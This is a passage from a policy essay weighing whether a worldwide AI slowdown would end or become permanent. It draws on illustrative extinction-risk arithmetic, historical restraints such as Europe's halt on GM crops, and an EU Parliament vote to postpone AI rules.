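But even these readers have some reason to care how long the rule lasts. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, continue in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might reduce them. If these dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of extinction before the rule ended would be about 0.3 percent in the first case, 2 percent in the second and 17 percent in the third. In the third case, a slowdown that removed a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI would then do more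 harm than good.

Enforcement could also change the society that eventually gets the technology. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of East Germans, who were still much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians decades after the Berlin Wall fell. A permanent restriction would still be a disaster for readers who care mainly about the distant future.

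### What each side can make of the comparison

Someone could accept everything in the first table and still expect an AI slowdown to become permanent. Those restraints ended before many people had adapted to them, and some never applied. A serious slowdown would more likely follow a frightening accident, and it would come with inspectors, penalties and a public that remembered the accident. Officials deciding whether to lift it would have worse evidence about safety than NIH had, and a growing overhang to fear. Under a worldwide agreement, there would also be no success in another country to press them to act. Europe's halt on GM crops ended after six years, but farmers there have hardly grown any since.

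People who expect a slowdown to collapse can also cite Europe. Despite the EU's long caution over GM crops, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the AI duties before they applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. AI developers are richer than the seed companies and their products have more users, and governments fear falling behind in AI more than they did in GM crops. Lawmakers who would not start modest duties on time seem unlikely to hold back the whole technology for decades, particularly when a rival could reach the same result with a small fraction of the chips.

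The collapse view fits the evidence better for restraints that one company or government can drop alone, as is the case for all six in the table. It is much less certain for a worldwide agreement, because nobody has tried one for AI and the pressure from rivals would be weaker while the agreement held.

Some better evidence should come in December 2027, when the EU's postponed duties are due to begin. Another postponement would suggest that even mild restrictions on AI are hard to bring into force. If the duties do begin, we can see whether the companies that have paid to comply start to defend them.
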